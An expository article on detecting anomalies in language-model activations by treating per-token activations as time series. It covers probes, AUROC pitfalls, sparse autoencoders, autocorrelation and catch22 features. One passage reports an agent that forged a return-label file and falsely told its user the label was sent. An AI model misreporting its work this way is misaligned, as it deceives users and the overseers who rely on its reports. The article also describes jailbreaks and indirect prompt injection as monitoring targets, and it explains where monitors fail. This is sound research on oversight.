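# Treating language model activations across tokens as time series to detect anomalies

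## Activations, tokens, probes and anomalies

A language model computes many numbers, called activations, for every token of text it reads or writes. Activation monitoring uses those numbers while the model runs to detect, for example, whether a user has tricked it into helping with a crime or whether it is misleading someone. Many monitors use the activations at a single token or average them over all tokens. A smaller body of work treats the activations as a time series, an ordered run of measurements, and looks for warning signs in their rises, swings and timing. Tracking a network's hidden states word by word is an old idea. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes how Jeffrey Elman did this in 1991 with a small network as it processed sentences.

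### From text to an array of numbers

Tokens are words or pieces of words. To generate text, a model takes all the text so far as input and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling step uses those scores to pick one token, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs.

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of L layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. The standard account of what happens next comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Every layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream: the original vector plus the output of every layer so far. A layer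 has two parts. Its attention part copies information from the vectors at earlier positions into the vector at the current one, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron) part transforms each position on its own. Leaving out some rescaling, the activation at layer ℓ and token position t is

h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + attention(ℓ, t) + MLP(ℓ, t)

A position cannot attend to later positions, so h(ℓ, t) depends only on tokens 1 to t. After the last layer, the model converts h(L, t) into scores for token t+1.

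That gives one vector of d numbers for each of L layers at each of T positions, an array of L by T by d. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese models, lists 61 layers and a width of 7,168 for the larger model, V4-Pro. For a text of 2,000 tokens the array holds 61 × 2,000 × 7,168 = 874,496,000 numbers, or about 1.75 gigabytes at two bytes each. The text itself would fit in some ten kilobytes. (V4-Pro actually carries four vectors per position and mixes them into one before each layer. The count here covers what the layers take in, and the full stream is four times as large.)

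Detectors use a reduced form of this data. Selecting one layer gives a matrix of 2,000 rows and 7,168 columns, called the activation series. Reducing each row to a single number gives a score series of 2,000 values.

### Two axes that both get called time

One can step through the array across tokens or across layers, and the literature describes both in terms of time. *Chaos in reason* (2026) distinguishes horizontal trajectories, which follow the newest token at one layer as the text grows, from vertical trajectories, which follow one token up through the layers. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) adds the training run as a third kind of time, alongside layers and generation.

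A paper's title can suggest a time series across tokens when the series runs across layers. *LLM Hallucination Detection* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applies a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies, to "hidden-layer temporal signals" built by sampling across layers. The literature review in *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) covers much other work that also treats layers as a sequence.

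Results on one axis don't carry over to the other because the two behave too differently. The layer axis has a short, fixed length, 61 steps in V4-Pro, and each step applies different weights. The token axis can run to thousands of steps, all of which apply the same weights. Asking whether a score drifts over an answer, or how long a spike lasts, makes sense only because the weights are the same at every token. A monitor that has to step in before an answer is finished needs to treat the token axis as time.

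### Probes and anomaly detectors

The usual way to get from an activation to a score is a linear probe. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the tool on image classifiers and compared it to a thermometer: it takes a reading and leaves the network alone. For a yes-or-no property the formula is

s(t) = σ(w · h(t) + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

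Here h(t) is the activation at the chosen layer, w is a list of d weights and b is a constant. The dot product w · h(t) multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, which measures how far the activation points in the direction w. The function σ maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. To fit w and b, researchers collect activations from texts they have labelled, for example as harmful or harmless, and adjust the weights until the scores match the labels.

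That such simple probes work is a little surprising. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues find support for a weak version, that some concepts correspond to directions, and substantial evidence against the claim that all do. Probes also need little computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, read layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B to spot conversations in which a model's answer could lead to serious harm. Their probes performed as well as medium-sized language models on the same task and used about a millionth of the computation, because the monitored model had already computed the activations.

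A probe of this kind is a supervised detector, so it needs examples of what it should find. To build an anomaly detector, people collect only normal data, measure how the data vary, and flag whatever falls outside that range. This suits problems nobody has seen yet, but the detector will flag anything unusual, including a harmless question in a rare language.

It is hard to decide how wide a range to treat as normal. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) wanted to check whether a company that serves a model is running the model it advertises. They scored each token by how far the output departed from that of a trusted copy, and used honest runs to set the acceptable range. Pooling honest runs from different hardware widened the range, and for one model the averaged score could then no longer reliably detect a small change in the randomness of sampling. Summaries of the same per-token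 scores that gave more weight to rare, large departures could still detect it.

### Why a high AUROC can hide a poor alarm

Researchers mostly grade detectors by AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall (the share of real cases caught) against the false positive rate (the share of benign cases flagged) as the alarm threshold changes. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. A perfect detector gets 1, random guessing gets 0.5, and a result well below 0.5 means the detector ranks cases backwards.

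AUROC gives equal weight to all false positive rates, but in practice only strict thresholds are usable, because looser ones produce too many false positives. False positive rates below 1% account for at most 0.01 of the AUROC, so a detector that caught no anomalies in that range and all of them above it would still score 0.99.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe to detect false claims in the reports that AI agents give their users. Its AUROC was 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, it caught 18.9% of the deceptive runs. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. The test had only 37 deceptive runs, so 18.9% means seven, and the exact figures deserve little weight. The false alarm rates are also per turn rather than per run. Runs in this benchmark averaged 16 turns, and if false alarms occurred independently on each turn, a 1%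 rate would flag about 15% of innocent 16-turn runs.

McKenzie and colleagues report a similar gap. Their best probe had an average AUROC above 0.95 on development data, but on the test sets it detected 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false positive rate. The best language-model monitor detected 55%.

Suppose a detector with 43% recall and a 1% false positive rate per conversation runs on 100,000 conversations, 100 of which contain what it is meant to detect. It would flag 43 of those 100 and 999 of the other 99,900, so about one alarm in 24 would be real. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% at the same recall would make 30% of the alarms real. On a test set that is half positive, like the ones McKenzie and colleagues used, 98% of the original detector's alarms would be correct. They conclude that such a probe can't be used alone where a false alarm directly affects the user, but that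 it may work well as a first filter that uses little compute, followed by a check that uses more.

Time series methods should therefore be judged by recall at 1%. A temporal feature that raises AUROC from 0.95 to 0.97 may not improve that recall at all. If a feature removes false alarms caused by a single odd token, it may be worth having even though AUROC barely changes.

### Jailbreaks, deception and distribution shift

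Papers in this area chase different targets, and a method that works on one has no automatic claim on the others.

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model do what it was trained to refuse. An attempt can fail, so detecting an attempt is different from detecting a successful attack. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) classifies only the prompt and does not address whether the attack succeeded. *TrajGuard* (2026) monitors the answer as the model writes it. Its central observation is that under attack, the activations drift away from benign regions and stay away, rather than jumping briefly at a single token.

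Deception means misleading someone, which is different from being wrong. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, agents had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to the user's friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the label's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. Both failed at the task, but only the second deceived the user, and it got the higher task-completion score. Zhang and colleagues count a report as deceptive only if it misleads the user about something material, judged against what the agent had seen or done by that point. The report can do this by making a false claim, leaving out a known fact, or describing a known problem evasively. The definition makes no claim about the agent's intentions. It does let us identify the turn where the deception occurs. The agent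 sees the evidence at one turn and writes the misleading sentence at a later one, possibly much later, with a lot of honest work in between.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a detector was built on and the data it is used on, and it can occur without anyone doing anything wrong. McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on synthetic conversations and tested it mostly on natural ones. Adding as few as 32 examples from the new setting to the training data improved the probe significantly. Shift can also reverse a detector's rankings. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes meant to detect whether a statement is true scored an AUROC near zero in deceptive contexts when they were fitted only on contexts where the model complied, so they ranked true and false statements almost exactly backwards. Probes fitted on a mixture of both contexts scored 1.000 at the final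 layer, so the information was present, but the first probes had learned the wrong way to read it.

So shift is both something to detect and a possible confounder when detecting the other two. For example, a detector that flags jailbreaks may be responding to their unusual formatting.

### Replaying a text

Most experiments in this field record activations by running a finished text through the model again, rather than while the model is generating it. This reproduces the original series because only the sampling step is random. Once the tokens are fixed, the activations are a deterministic function of the token sequence and the model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues explain that the model can process a finished text in one parallel pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

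On real hardware the match is close but not exact. Computers round when they add, so the order of additions changes the last digits, and that order depends on the chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. These differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, after which the texts diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt, always taking the top-scoring token, gave 80 different outputs. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 16 of 20 repeated runs matched token for token. Replay avoids this divergence because it holds the tokens fixed, so only the rounding differences remain.

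A replay must use the same tokens the model originally processed. In ordinary chat, DeepSeek-V4 drops its reasoning from earlier turns when a new user message arrives, but it keeps that reasoning when it is using tools. A replay that handles this incorrectly produces an activation series for a text the model never processed.

The activations also have to come from the right model. Zhang and colleagues had transcripts from Gemini, whose activations outsiders can't read, so they replayed them through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash. Their probe therefore reads the activations of one model processing another model's lie. That it works at all suggests that much of the signal is in the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that matching activations show that a text and a series belong together, but not who wrote the text.

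If the tokens determine the activations, the series contains no information that the text and the weights don't already contain. Alain and Bengio met the same puzzle with layers, since no layer can add information about the input, yet the deeper layers were easier to classify from. They explained that a network rearranges information into a form that a simple classifier can use. To illustrate this, they printed a photograph of a lion next to the same picture as raw computer code, and noted that only the photograph would help a person who has to run from the lion.

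The case for time series features has to be that they make information easier to read. They may add little, because attention has already copied information from earlier tokens into the current activation, so a probe on one late token may have access to most of the history. But a probe learns one direction from limited data, and its score at any single token is noisy. Two answers can also have the same average score when one stays at a middling value throughout and the other is low except for a long, high stretch near the end. A person looking at the two plots would treat them differently, but it is an open question whether the shape of the series adds anything useful to its average level.

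## Turning activations into series, and how those series behave

The activation series from one layer of V4-Pro consists of 7,168 parallel time series. That is too many to inspect as plots, and most statistical methods for time series assume far fewer. Most detectors therefore begin by reducing each activation to one or a few numbers. Later steps can't recover what this reduction discards, so the choice of reduction determines which changes a detector can find.

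### Ways to reduce an activation

The most common choice is to project each token's activation h(t) onto a probe direction w, which gives the series w · h(t) + b. This series reflects only movement along w, so in V4-Pro it omits movement in the other 7,167 of the 7,168 dimensions.

The probe's last step, the function σ, also compresses high scores. It maps 5 to 0.993 and 10 to 0.99995, so a large swing between them almost disappears. The raw value, called the logit, is therefore better for measuring volatility. *Model vs. User* (2026), a study of which values prevail over a long conversation, uses logits. After each turn, it applies one probe per value to the last token, then rescales each logit by the mean and standard deviation of that probe's training scores to make the probes comparable. The series is the difference between the rescaled logits of two competing values, with only one reading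 per turn, and its last entry minus its first is the "net drift". *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) has a probe probability for every token, but computes it with a running maximum over the tokens so far, so neighbouring probabilities are based on overlapping sets of tokens.

Without labelled examples, one can track the distance ‖h(t) − μ‖ between the activation h(t) and μ, the mean activation on normal text. A common refinement, the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to departures in directions where normal activations vary little. Either distance measures how unusual an activation is, but not in what way it is unusual.

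The norm ‖h(t)‖, the length of the activation vector, is simpler still, but outliers can distort it. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, note that a few tokens have activations ten to a hundred times longer than any other token's. The first token of a text is always one. Qwen3-8B sometimes has a second, often a digit. In some of that model's layers, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for nearly all the error in reconstructing the activations. The variance or maximum of a raw norm series would mostly measure whether the text contains such a token.

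Principal components are the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Projecting onto the first few keeps the largest variation and needs no labels, but a property that matters for safety may cause only small variation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a component computed from activations recorded while models played different roles, and one end of it corresponds to the usual assistant persona. The paper averaged the projection over each response and tracked this average through long conversations with three models. The average often started low or fell in conversations about philosophy and therapy. It stayed level in coding, and in writing tasks it sometimes started low and then rose. A detector that treated every low value as an anomaly would flag some ordinary creative writing. Another option is to slide a window along the text and track how the variance is spread across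 the components, which gives a covariance-spectrum series.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take the opposite approach and turn each activation into more numbers, nearly all of them zero. An SAE is a small network that rebuilds the activation from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions:

f(t) = g(W_enc h(t) + b_enc)

ĥ(t) = W_dec f(t) + b_dec

The list f(t) records how strongly each dictionary entry, or feature, is active. The function g sets most of the list to zero, and ĥ(t) is the reconstruction of h(t). Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b so that ĥ(t) comes close to h(t) while few features are active. By reading the passages that activate a feature, people can often give it a name, such as "sentence endings" or "math concepts". *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of about 16,000 features, with some 20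 active per token. Each feature has its own series, and nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for.

The SAE's reconstruction misses part of the activation, and that part appears in no feature's series. Bhalla and colleagues' SAEs explained about 94% of the variance in the small model Pythia-160M, but only about 75% in Gemma 2 2B. The series also flicker, because g has a cut-off and a feature that hovers near it switches off and on again. Cagnetta and Acevedo found that, for a typical feature, 5% to 11% of active runs were followed by a gap of exactly one token before the feature came back. Bridging those gaps raised the average run length in a layer by 10% to 44%. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) prove that some of this flicker is unavoidable. If the activations around a point vary in at least as many dimensions as the SAE has active features, an accurate SAE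 must give some neighbouring points different sets of active features. A feature series can therefore jump because of the dictionary, even when the model's activation has barely moved. A simple way to avoid this is to project the activation onto the feature's direction, as with a probe, which gives a continuous series without a cut-off.

### A Fourier transform across layers

Li and colleagues' Fourier method builds all its series across the layers at a single token. It reads four vectors in every layer: the attention output, the residual stream after that output is added, the MLP output and the residual stream at the end of the layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so each of its 4,096 dimensions gives a signal of 128 steps. The method keeps the strongest non-constant frequency in each signal, and a classifier uses the 4,096 results to decide whether the answer is a hallucination.

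The detector does not use the order of the tokens, so it is a static probe with an elaborate input. Li and colleagues tried six positions in the question and answer and got the best results at the end of the answer. On the question set TriviaQA, the detector's AUROC with Qwen-2.5-7B was 92.1 out of 100, against 73.4 for the best alternative. On TruthfulQA, its lead was 10.1 points with Llama but only 1.2 with Qwen.

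There are two reasons to doubt that frequencies explain the gain. First, none of the ten baselines is an ordinary probe trained on the same labels at the same token. Second, two of the four vectors are running totals and the other two are what a sublayer adds, so the signal alternates between totals and additions by construction. The strongest frequency may often be that alternation, in which case its strength mostly reflects how large the residual stream is in that dimension. Li and colleagues found that the transform worked better than taking each dimension's maximum, but that comparison doesn't resolve either doubt.

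Other work on the layer axis discards token order. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) traces a "trajectory" for each word in the vocabulary by averaging the activations at each layer over all the positions in a corpus where that word comes next.

### How long activations stay correlated

Across tokens, the basic question is how quickly an activation series forgets its past. Cagnetta and Acevedo measure this with an autocorrelation function for whole activations rather than for a single score:

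c(ℓ, τ) = E[φ(ℓ, T−τ) · φ(ℓ, T)]

The vector φ is the activation at layer ℓ after subtracting the average activation for that position and rescaling so that its mean squared length is 1. T is the last token, τ is the lag, and E is an average over many texts. A value of 1 means that the activation τ tokens back always equals the last one, and 0 means that the two are uncorrelated on average.

They explain long correlations by proposing that a layer encodes each fact about the text, such as its topic, in the same direction at every token where that fact holds. To test this, they needed text whose hidden facts are known, so they used an artificial grammar called the Random Hierarchy Model. Each sentence starts as one of 32 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with another pair, and after five rounds there are 32 tokens. Each hidden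 symbol therefore expands into a block of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 tokens. They trained a five-layer transformer on 268 million of these sentences until its predictions were close to the best possible.

If the explanation is right, the autocorrelation should drop in steps, at the lags where the earlier token falls outside a stretch over which the model retains a hidden symbol. It did drop this way, falling in layer 3 by a factor of 8.5 between lags 3 and 4 and by a factor of 24 between lags 7 and 8. The codes of the relevant hidden symbols accounted for 55% to 95% of the measured correlation in layer 4. The steps also appeared one at a time during training, as the model learned each level of the grammar. The first layer had no measurable correlation beyond a few tokens.

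The last layer did not fit this pattern. Its autocorrelation peaked at a tenth of layer 3's, because its activations mostly encode what comes next. Before any training, every layer had a small positive autocorrelation that was the same at all lags. An untrained attention layer averages almost evenly over the preceding text, so any two positions receive much of the same input. A network can therefore produce correlated activations without having learned anything, although training removed most of this correlation. The experiment covered only one grammar and one training run.

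The pattern is similar in real text. Across five open models, deeper layers had higher autocorrelation at any lag. The autocorrelation decayed within a few tokens in the shallowest layers and stayed flat across the whole context in the deepest.

Cagnetta and Acevedo show that the flat tail is an offset, although it resembles very long memory. Each text has its own average activation, which all of its tokens share. When they shuffled the tokens of each text, the decay disappeared and the flat part stayed. When they subtracted each text's average, the flat part disappeared. The part that remained grew through the first half of the network and then levelled off.

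This affects the choice of detector, because a plain average over tokens captures an offset completely. The long tails in deep layers are therefore not a reason to use time series methods, which must rely on movement around a text's average, where memory is shorter. In Gemma 2 2B, the typical active run of an SAE feature grew from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to 1.8 in later ones, counting any gap as the end of a run. Shuffling reduced this to between 1.1 and 1.3, so token order does contribute. A minority of features stay active for tens of tokens.

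To check that such features cause the correlation, Cagnetta and Acevedo took the 500 longest active runs among the most persistent features of a deep layer. In each run, they deleted the feature's direction from every activation except the last, then measured the autocorrelation again. Deleting this one persistent feature lowered the autocorrelation by 3% to 13%, depending on the model and the texts. Deleting a feature that was active at the start of the run but didn't last lowered it by at most 0.7%. Deleting all active features lowered it by 44% to 68%, and part of the remaining autocorrelation is in what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

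The control is a little weaker than it looks, because in the one case where they compared sizes, the control feature was smaller. It made up a median 0.29% of the activation's squared length, compared with 1.2% for the persistent feature. Still, the drop in that case was 3.0% for the persistent feature and 0.0% for the control, a larger gap than a fourfold difference in size would suggest.

### Statistics that change with position

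Most time series statistics assume stationarity. A single value for a series' variance or lag-1 autocorrelation describes the series well only if that quantity stays constant throughout. Lubana and colleagues tested this assumption on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 2B by comparing the models' activations with a surrogate built to be stationary.

At each position they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations, roughly the number of independent ways activations at that position differ from one text to another. It rose steadily along the text, while the surrogate's stayed nearly constant. The autocorrelation at a given lag also changed with position, while the surrogate's barely changed. So activations at the 400th token of an answer come from a different distribution than those at the 40th, even when nothing unusual is happening.

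They also projected each activation onto the subspace spanned by the earlier activations to measure how much of it they could explain. A context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance. A random 500-dimensional subspace of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would capture only about 12% of a vector's squared length on average, so most of the 80% comes from similarity to the context rather than from the size of the subspace.

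Standard SAEs model none of this behavior. Their training objective sums a separate penalty for each token, and Lubana and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that features at different tokens are independent. The objective also assumes that an activation late in a text needs no more features than an early one, although the dimension of the activations keeps growing.

### Slow and fast features

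Two groups responded by building SAEs that use token order, and both call the result a temporal SAE. Bhalla and colleagues reserve 20% of the dictionary for "high-level" features. During training, an extra term favors similar values for these features on adjacent tokens of one text and different values across texts. The other 80% of the dictionary reconstructs the remainder. Although the training used no labels, the high-level features grouped exam questions by subject, and the low-level ones grouped tokens by part of speech. When the researchers joined unrelated passages, the high-level features switched near the joins, but some persisted into the next passage, so even a good slow feature can stay active after the content it tracks has ended.

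In the conference version of *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) split each activation into a part that an attention layer can predict from the past and a sparse "novel" part. To see what each part captures, they applied a Fourier transform across tokens and divided the spectrum into a slow half and a fast half with equal energy. The predictable part had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow half and 0.18 to the fast half, while the novel part had similarities of 0.19 and 0.75. Standard SAEs were more similar to the fast half (0.54) than to the slow half (about 0.36).

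The predictable, slow-changing part made up roughly 80% of the reconstruction by length but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the novel part explained about 65%. A monitor that follows only the predictable part would therefore miss most of the variation.

Both designs fix in advance which features should be slow. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide. Each feature j has a state that blends its previous value with the new activation a:

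state_j(t) = λ_j · state_j(t−1) + (1 − λ_j) · a_j(t)

The number λ_j lies between 0 and 0.999, and training raises it if carrying the feature forward helps to reconstruct later activations. After training, most features were fast and a small fraction were slow. Fast features tended to respond to nouns and letter patterns, while slow ones responded more at punctuation and conjunctions. The combined state of the slow features tracked the text's topic.

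Luo and colleagues also found that the preset feature groups in Bhalla and colleagues' temporal SAE don't separate cleanly by persistence. On Pythia-160M, Bhalla and colleagues reported a roughness of 0.09 for high-level features and 0.17 for low-level ones. Luo and colleagues trained their own version and got 0.18 for high-level features and 0.11 for low-level ones. On Gemma 2 2B, both papers found that the high-level group is smoother. The label "slow" on a group of features is therefore worth checking on the model at hand.

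Luo and colleagues tested their features on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. The agent may act on it hundreds of tokens later. They replayed agent transcripts through Gemma 2 2B, trained a probe on the last token of the untrusted text, and applied it up to 350 tokens later. They used only failed attacks so that the probe couldn't rely on detecting the harmful action. Fast features and standard SAEs gave the strongest signal at the injection, but the accuracy of probes on them fell towards chance at later tokens, while the slow features kept a clearer signal.

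Part of that follows from arithmetic, since a state keeps 70% of its weight after 350 tokens with λ = 0.999 but only 3% with λ = 0.99. The slow features are in effect running averages of earlier evidence, and anyone could also compute a running average of a probe's scores. Luo and colleagues compared their features with running averages added to a finished SAE and found that learning the features and time scales together worked better, but they tested general quality, not injection detection. The probe's direction was also fixed at the injection, so the injection experiment doesn't show whether the information was lost from later activations or had moved to another direction.

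### What this means for measuring a series

The statistics of normal text change with position, so a feature computed over a whole answer depends on the answer's length. A variance taken over 2,000 tokens mixes early and late behaviour in different proportions from one taken over 200. If harmful answers also tend to be longer, the feature will appear to detect harm. Bhalla and colleagues found this problem in Anthropic's harmlessness dataset, where people chose between pairs of responses. The rejected responses were longer, and several features that seemed to separate them from the chosen ones were tracking length.

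To make the series comparable, one can subtract the average for each position, as Cagnetta and Acevedo do, drop the first token, and set thresholds on normal texts of similar length. Subtracting each text's own average is riskier because it isolates the movement but also removes the offset, which may be the best evidence of an anomaly.

The choice of layer sets the time scale. A spike that lasts five tokens is long in a layer where correlations die out after three tokens, but unremarkable in one where they last for fifty. Window lengths and persistence thresholds therefore don't carry over from one layer to another. They don't carry over between directions in the same layer either, because Luo and colleagues found that persistence varies widely from feature to feature. The autocorrelation of whole activations averages over all directions, so the relevant measure for a monitor is the autocorrelation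 of its own score series.

That autocorrelation also determines how much evidence a long text contains. Suppose a score follows a first-order autoregressive process, in which each value equals r times the previous one plus fresh noise. The correlation at lag k is then r^k. If the scores have variance σ², the variance of their average over n tokens is

(σ²/n) · [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) r^k], summed over k from 1 to n − 1

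For a long series the bracket approaches (1 + r)/(1 − r). Independent scores would give σ²/n, so the correlated series is worth only

n_eff = n(1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent tokens. With r = 0.9 and n = 1,000 this is 1,000 × 0.1/1.9, or about 53. With r = 0.99 it is 5.

A researcher who treats correlated tokens as independent will be far too confident. Suppose the average score of a 1,000-token answer is 0.1 standard deviations above normal. If the tokens were independent, the average would be 3.2 standard errors above normal, which looks like a clear anomaly. With 53 effective tokens, it is only 0.7 standard errors above normal, which is within ordinary variation.

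The formula assumes that correlations fade to zero, so it can understate the problem in real series. If correlations instead level off at a value c, as they do in the deep layers before each text's average is removed, the variance of the average can't fall below cσ², however long the text is. If c is 0.1, any text is equivalent to at most ten independent tokens. Thousands of tokens from one conversation are then closer to one example than to thousands, so a fair test requires putting all of them in either the training data or the test data.

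## Feature sets for time series

The tokens of one text are strongly related, so it makes sense to treat each text as a single example and describe its score series with one row of numbers. Each number is a time series feature, such as the series' variance or lag-1 autocorrelation. With 500 texts and 22 features, this gives a table of 500 rows and 22 columns, however long the texts are.

Ordinary tools can handle a table with one row of features per text. If the texts have labels, a classifier such as logistic regression or a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) can learn which combinations of values go with, for example, deception. *TS2TabPFN* (2026) instead passes the rows to a model pretrained on tables. Without labels, an outlier detector can flag rows that lie far from those of normal texts. The features also have known meanings, so if a detector relies on the longest stretch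 of scores above the mean, a person can judge whether that is sensible.

The weak point is the choice of columns. A detector can't find a difference that none of its features measures.

### Choosing 22 features from thousands

Economists, physicists, doctors and engineers have all invented ways to describe a time series, usually with little regard for each other's work. The software library hctsa ("highly comparative time-series analysis") collects these methods. According to *Feature-Based Time-Series Analysis in R using the theft Package* (2022), it grew out of the first attempt to organize them across disciplines, and it computes more than 7,700 features. These include basic statistics, autocorrelations, measures of entropy and the parameters of fitted forecasting models. Many features come from the same method run with different settings. The library is slow and needs the commercial program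 Matlab.

In *catch22*, Lubba, Sethi and colleagues (2019) looked for a small subset of features that would perform nearly as well as the full set. They used 93 public classification tasks on subjects such as heartbeats, kitchen appliances and types of aeroplane. The tasks contained 147,198 series in total, each between 24 and 3,750 values long.

"catch22: CAnonical Time-series CHaracteristics" started with 7,658 features. It first removed 766 that depend on a series' mean or variance, because nearly all the test series had already been rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then removed 2,101 that failed to give a real number for at least one series in more than 80% of the datasets, which left 4,791.

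Next they tested every remaining feature on its own. For each task, a decision tree had to tell the classes apart using just that one number. The overall score of feature i was

score(i) = (1/93) Σ a(i, j) / ā(j), summed over the 93 tasks j

where a(i, j) is the feature's accuracy on task j and ā(j) is the average accuracy of all features on that task. Dividing by the average puts easy and hard tasks on the same scale. Lubba and colleagues also repeated the classification 1,000 times with shuffled labels, and found that 145 features did no better than chance. They kept the 710 features that scored more than one standard deviation above the mean.

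Many of these 710 features were near-duplicates. The researchers compared each feature's pattern of successes and failures across the 93 tasks, and grouped the features so that any two in a group had patterns with a correlation above 0.8. This gave 22 groups. They took one feature from each group, usually the best, but in six groups they chose a simpler one that did almost as well.

The 22 features together reached an average accuracy of 71.7%, compared with 77.2% for all 4,791. The loss was much larger on some tasks, such as one involving alcohol levels, where accuracy fell from 50.2% to 31.8%. Using only the 22 features cut the time needed for a series of 10,000 values from about 300 seconds to less than half a second.

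The name catch22 stands for "canonical time-series characteristics", but Lubba and colleagues say that other data would have produced a different set of 22 features. Their test series were mostly short and aligned, so a given position meant the same thing in each. The 145 features that did no better than chance mostly measured complex behaviour in longer series, and some of them might do better on a 2,000-token answer. The set also omits the mean and standard deviation, though a probe's mean score is an obvious thing to check first. *Beyond Mean Frametime* (2026) explains that catch22 rescales each series internally, and that an extended version, catch24, adds both features back.

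### Six features and a worked example

Let x(1), ..., x(T) be a score series with mean x̄ and standard deviation σ, and let z(t) = (x(t) − x̄)/σ be the rescaled series.

Skewness describes the shape of the distribution of scores:

skewness = (1/T) Σ z(t)³

Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and positive when a few scores lie far above the rest. It does not depend on the order of the scores. The corresponding catch22 feature, the location of the tallest bar in a histogram of the scores, does not depend on order either.

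The autocorrelation at lag k is

r(k) = Σ (x(t) − x̄)(x(t+k) − x̄) / Σ (x(t) − x̄)²

One catch22 feature is the first lag at which the autocorrelation r(k) drops below 1/e, about 0.37. This roughly measures how many tokens a value in the series stays correlated with later values.

For predictability, catch22 forecasts each value from the average of the three before it:

e(t) = z(t) − [z(t−1) + z(t−2) + z(t−3)]/3

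The feature is the standard deviation of these errors. It is small when a score moves slowly and large when it jumps about.

The spectrum shows how much of the movement happens at each frequency f, in cycles per token:

P(f) = |Σ z(t) e^(−2πift)|²

The highest frequency a token series can show is half a cycle per token, where values alternate between high and low at every token. One catch22 feature measures the power in the lowest fifth of the frequency range, which covers waves at least ten tokens long.

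Detrended fluctuation analysis measures whether movements persist over many time scales. It starts with a running total of the deviations from the mean:

Y(k) = Σ (x(t) − x̄), summed over t from 1 to k

One cuts Y into windows of n tokens, fits a straight line to each and computes F(n), the typical distance between Y and its line. If F(n) grows in proportion to n^α, then α is the slope of log F(n) against log n. Uncorrelated scores give an α of 0.5. A higher α means that high scores tend to follow high scores, even over long stretches. According to *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* (2026), natural language usually gives an α of 0.6 to 0.8 when suitably converted to numbers. The related features in catch22 measure how much of the range of window sizes a single exponent fits, rather than α itself.

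The last feature gives the timing of extremes. For a threshold θ, let m(θ) be the median position of all tokens with z(t) ≥ θ. Then

location(θ) = 2m(θ)/T − 1

runs from about −1 at the start of the text to 1 at the end. The feature is the median location as θ rises from 0 in steps of 0.01. A second version does the same for low values.

Suppose a probe gives these scores for two invented answers of eight tokens:

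- Late rise: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 3, 6, 4
- Scattered: 1, 6, 0, 3, 1, 0, 4, 1

Both series contain the same eight numbers, so both have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. Subtracting the mean from each value in the first series and dividing by the standard deviation gives −0.5, −1, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 2, 1. The cubes of these values add up to 6.75, and dividing by 8 gives a skewness of 0.84. The second series has the same skewness because skewness doesn't depend on the order of the values.

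In the late rise, the products of neighbouring deviations are 2, 2, 2, 2, −1, 4 and 8, which add up to 19. The squared deviations add up to 32, so the lag-1 autocorrelation is r(1) = 19/32 = 0.59. At lag 2 the products add up to only 2, so r(2) = 0.06, and the autocorrelation first drops below 0.37 at this lag. In the scattered series the lag-1 products add up to −19, so r(1) = −0.59 and the autocorrelation is already below 0.37 at lag 1.

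For the timing feature, thresholds up to 0.5 select tokens 6, 7 and 8 of the late rise. Their median position is 7, which gives a location of 2 × 7/8 − 1 = 0.75. Higher thresholds give 0.875 and then 0.75, so the median location across thresholds is 0.75. In the scattered series, thresholds up to 0.5 select tokens 2, 4 and 7, which gives a location of 0. Higher thresholds give 0.125 and then −0.5, so the median location is 0.

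| Feature | Late rise | Scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Skewness | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.59 | −0.59 |
| Timing of high values | 0.75 | 0 |

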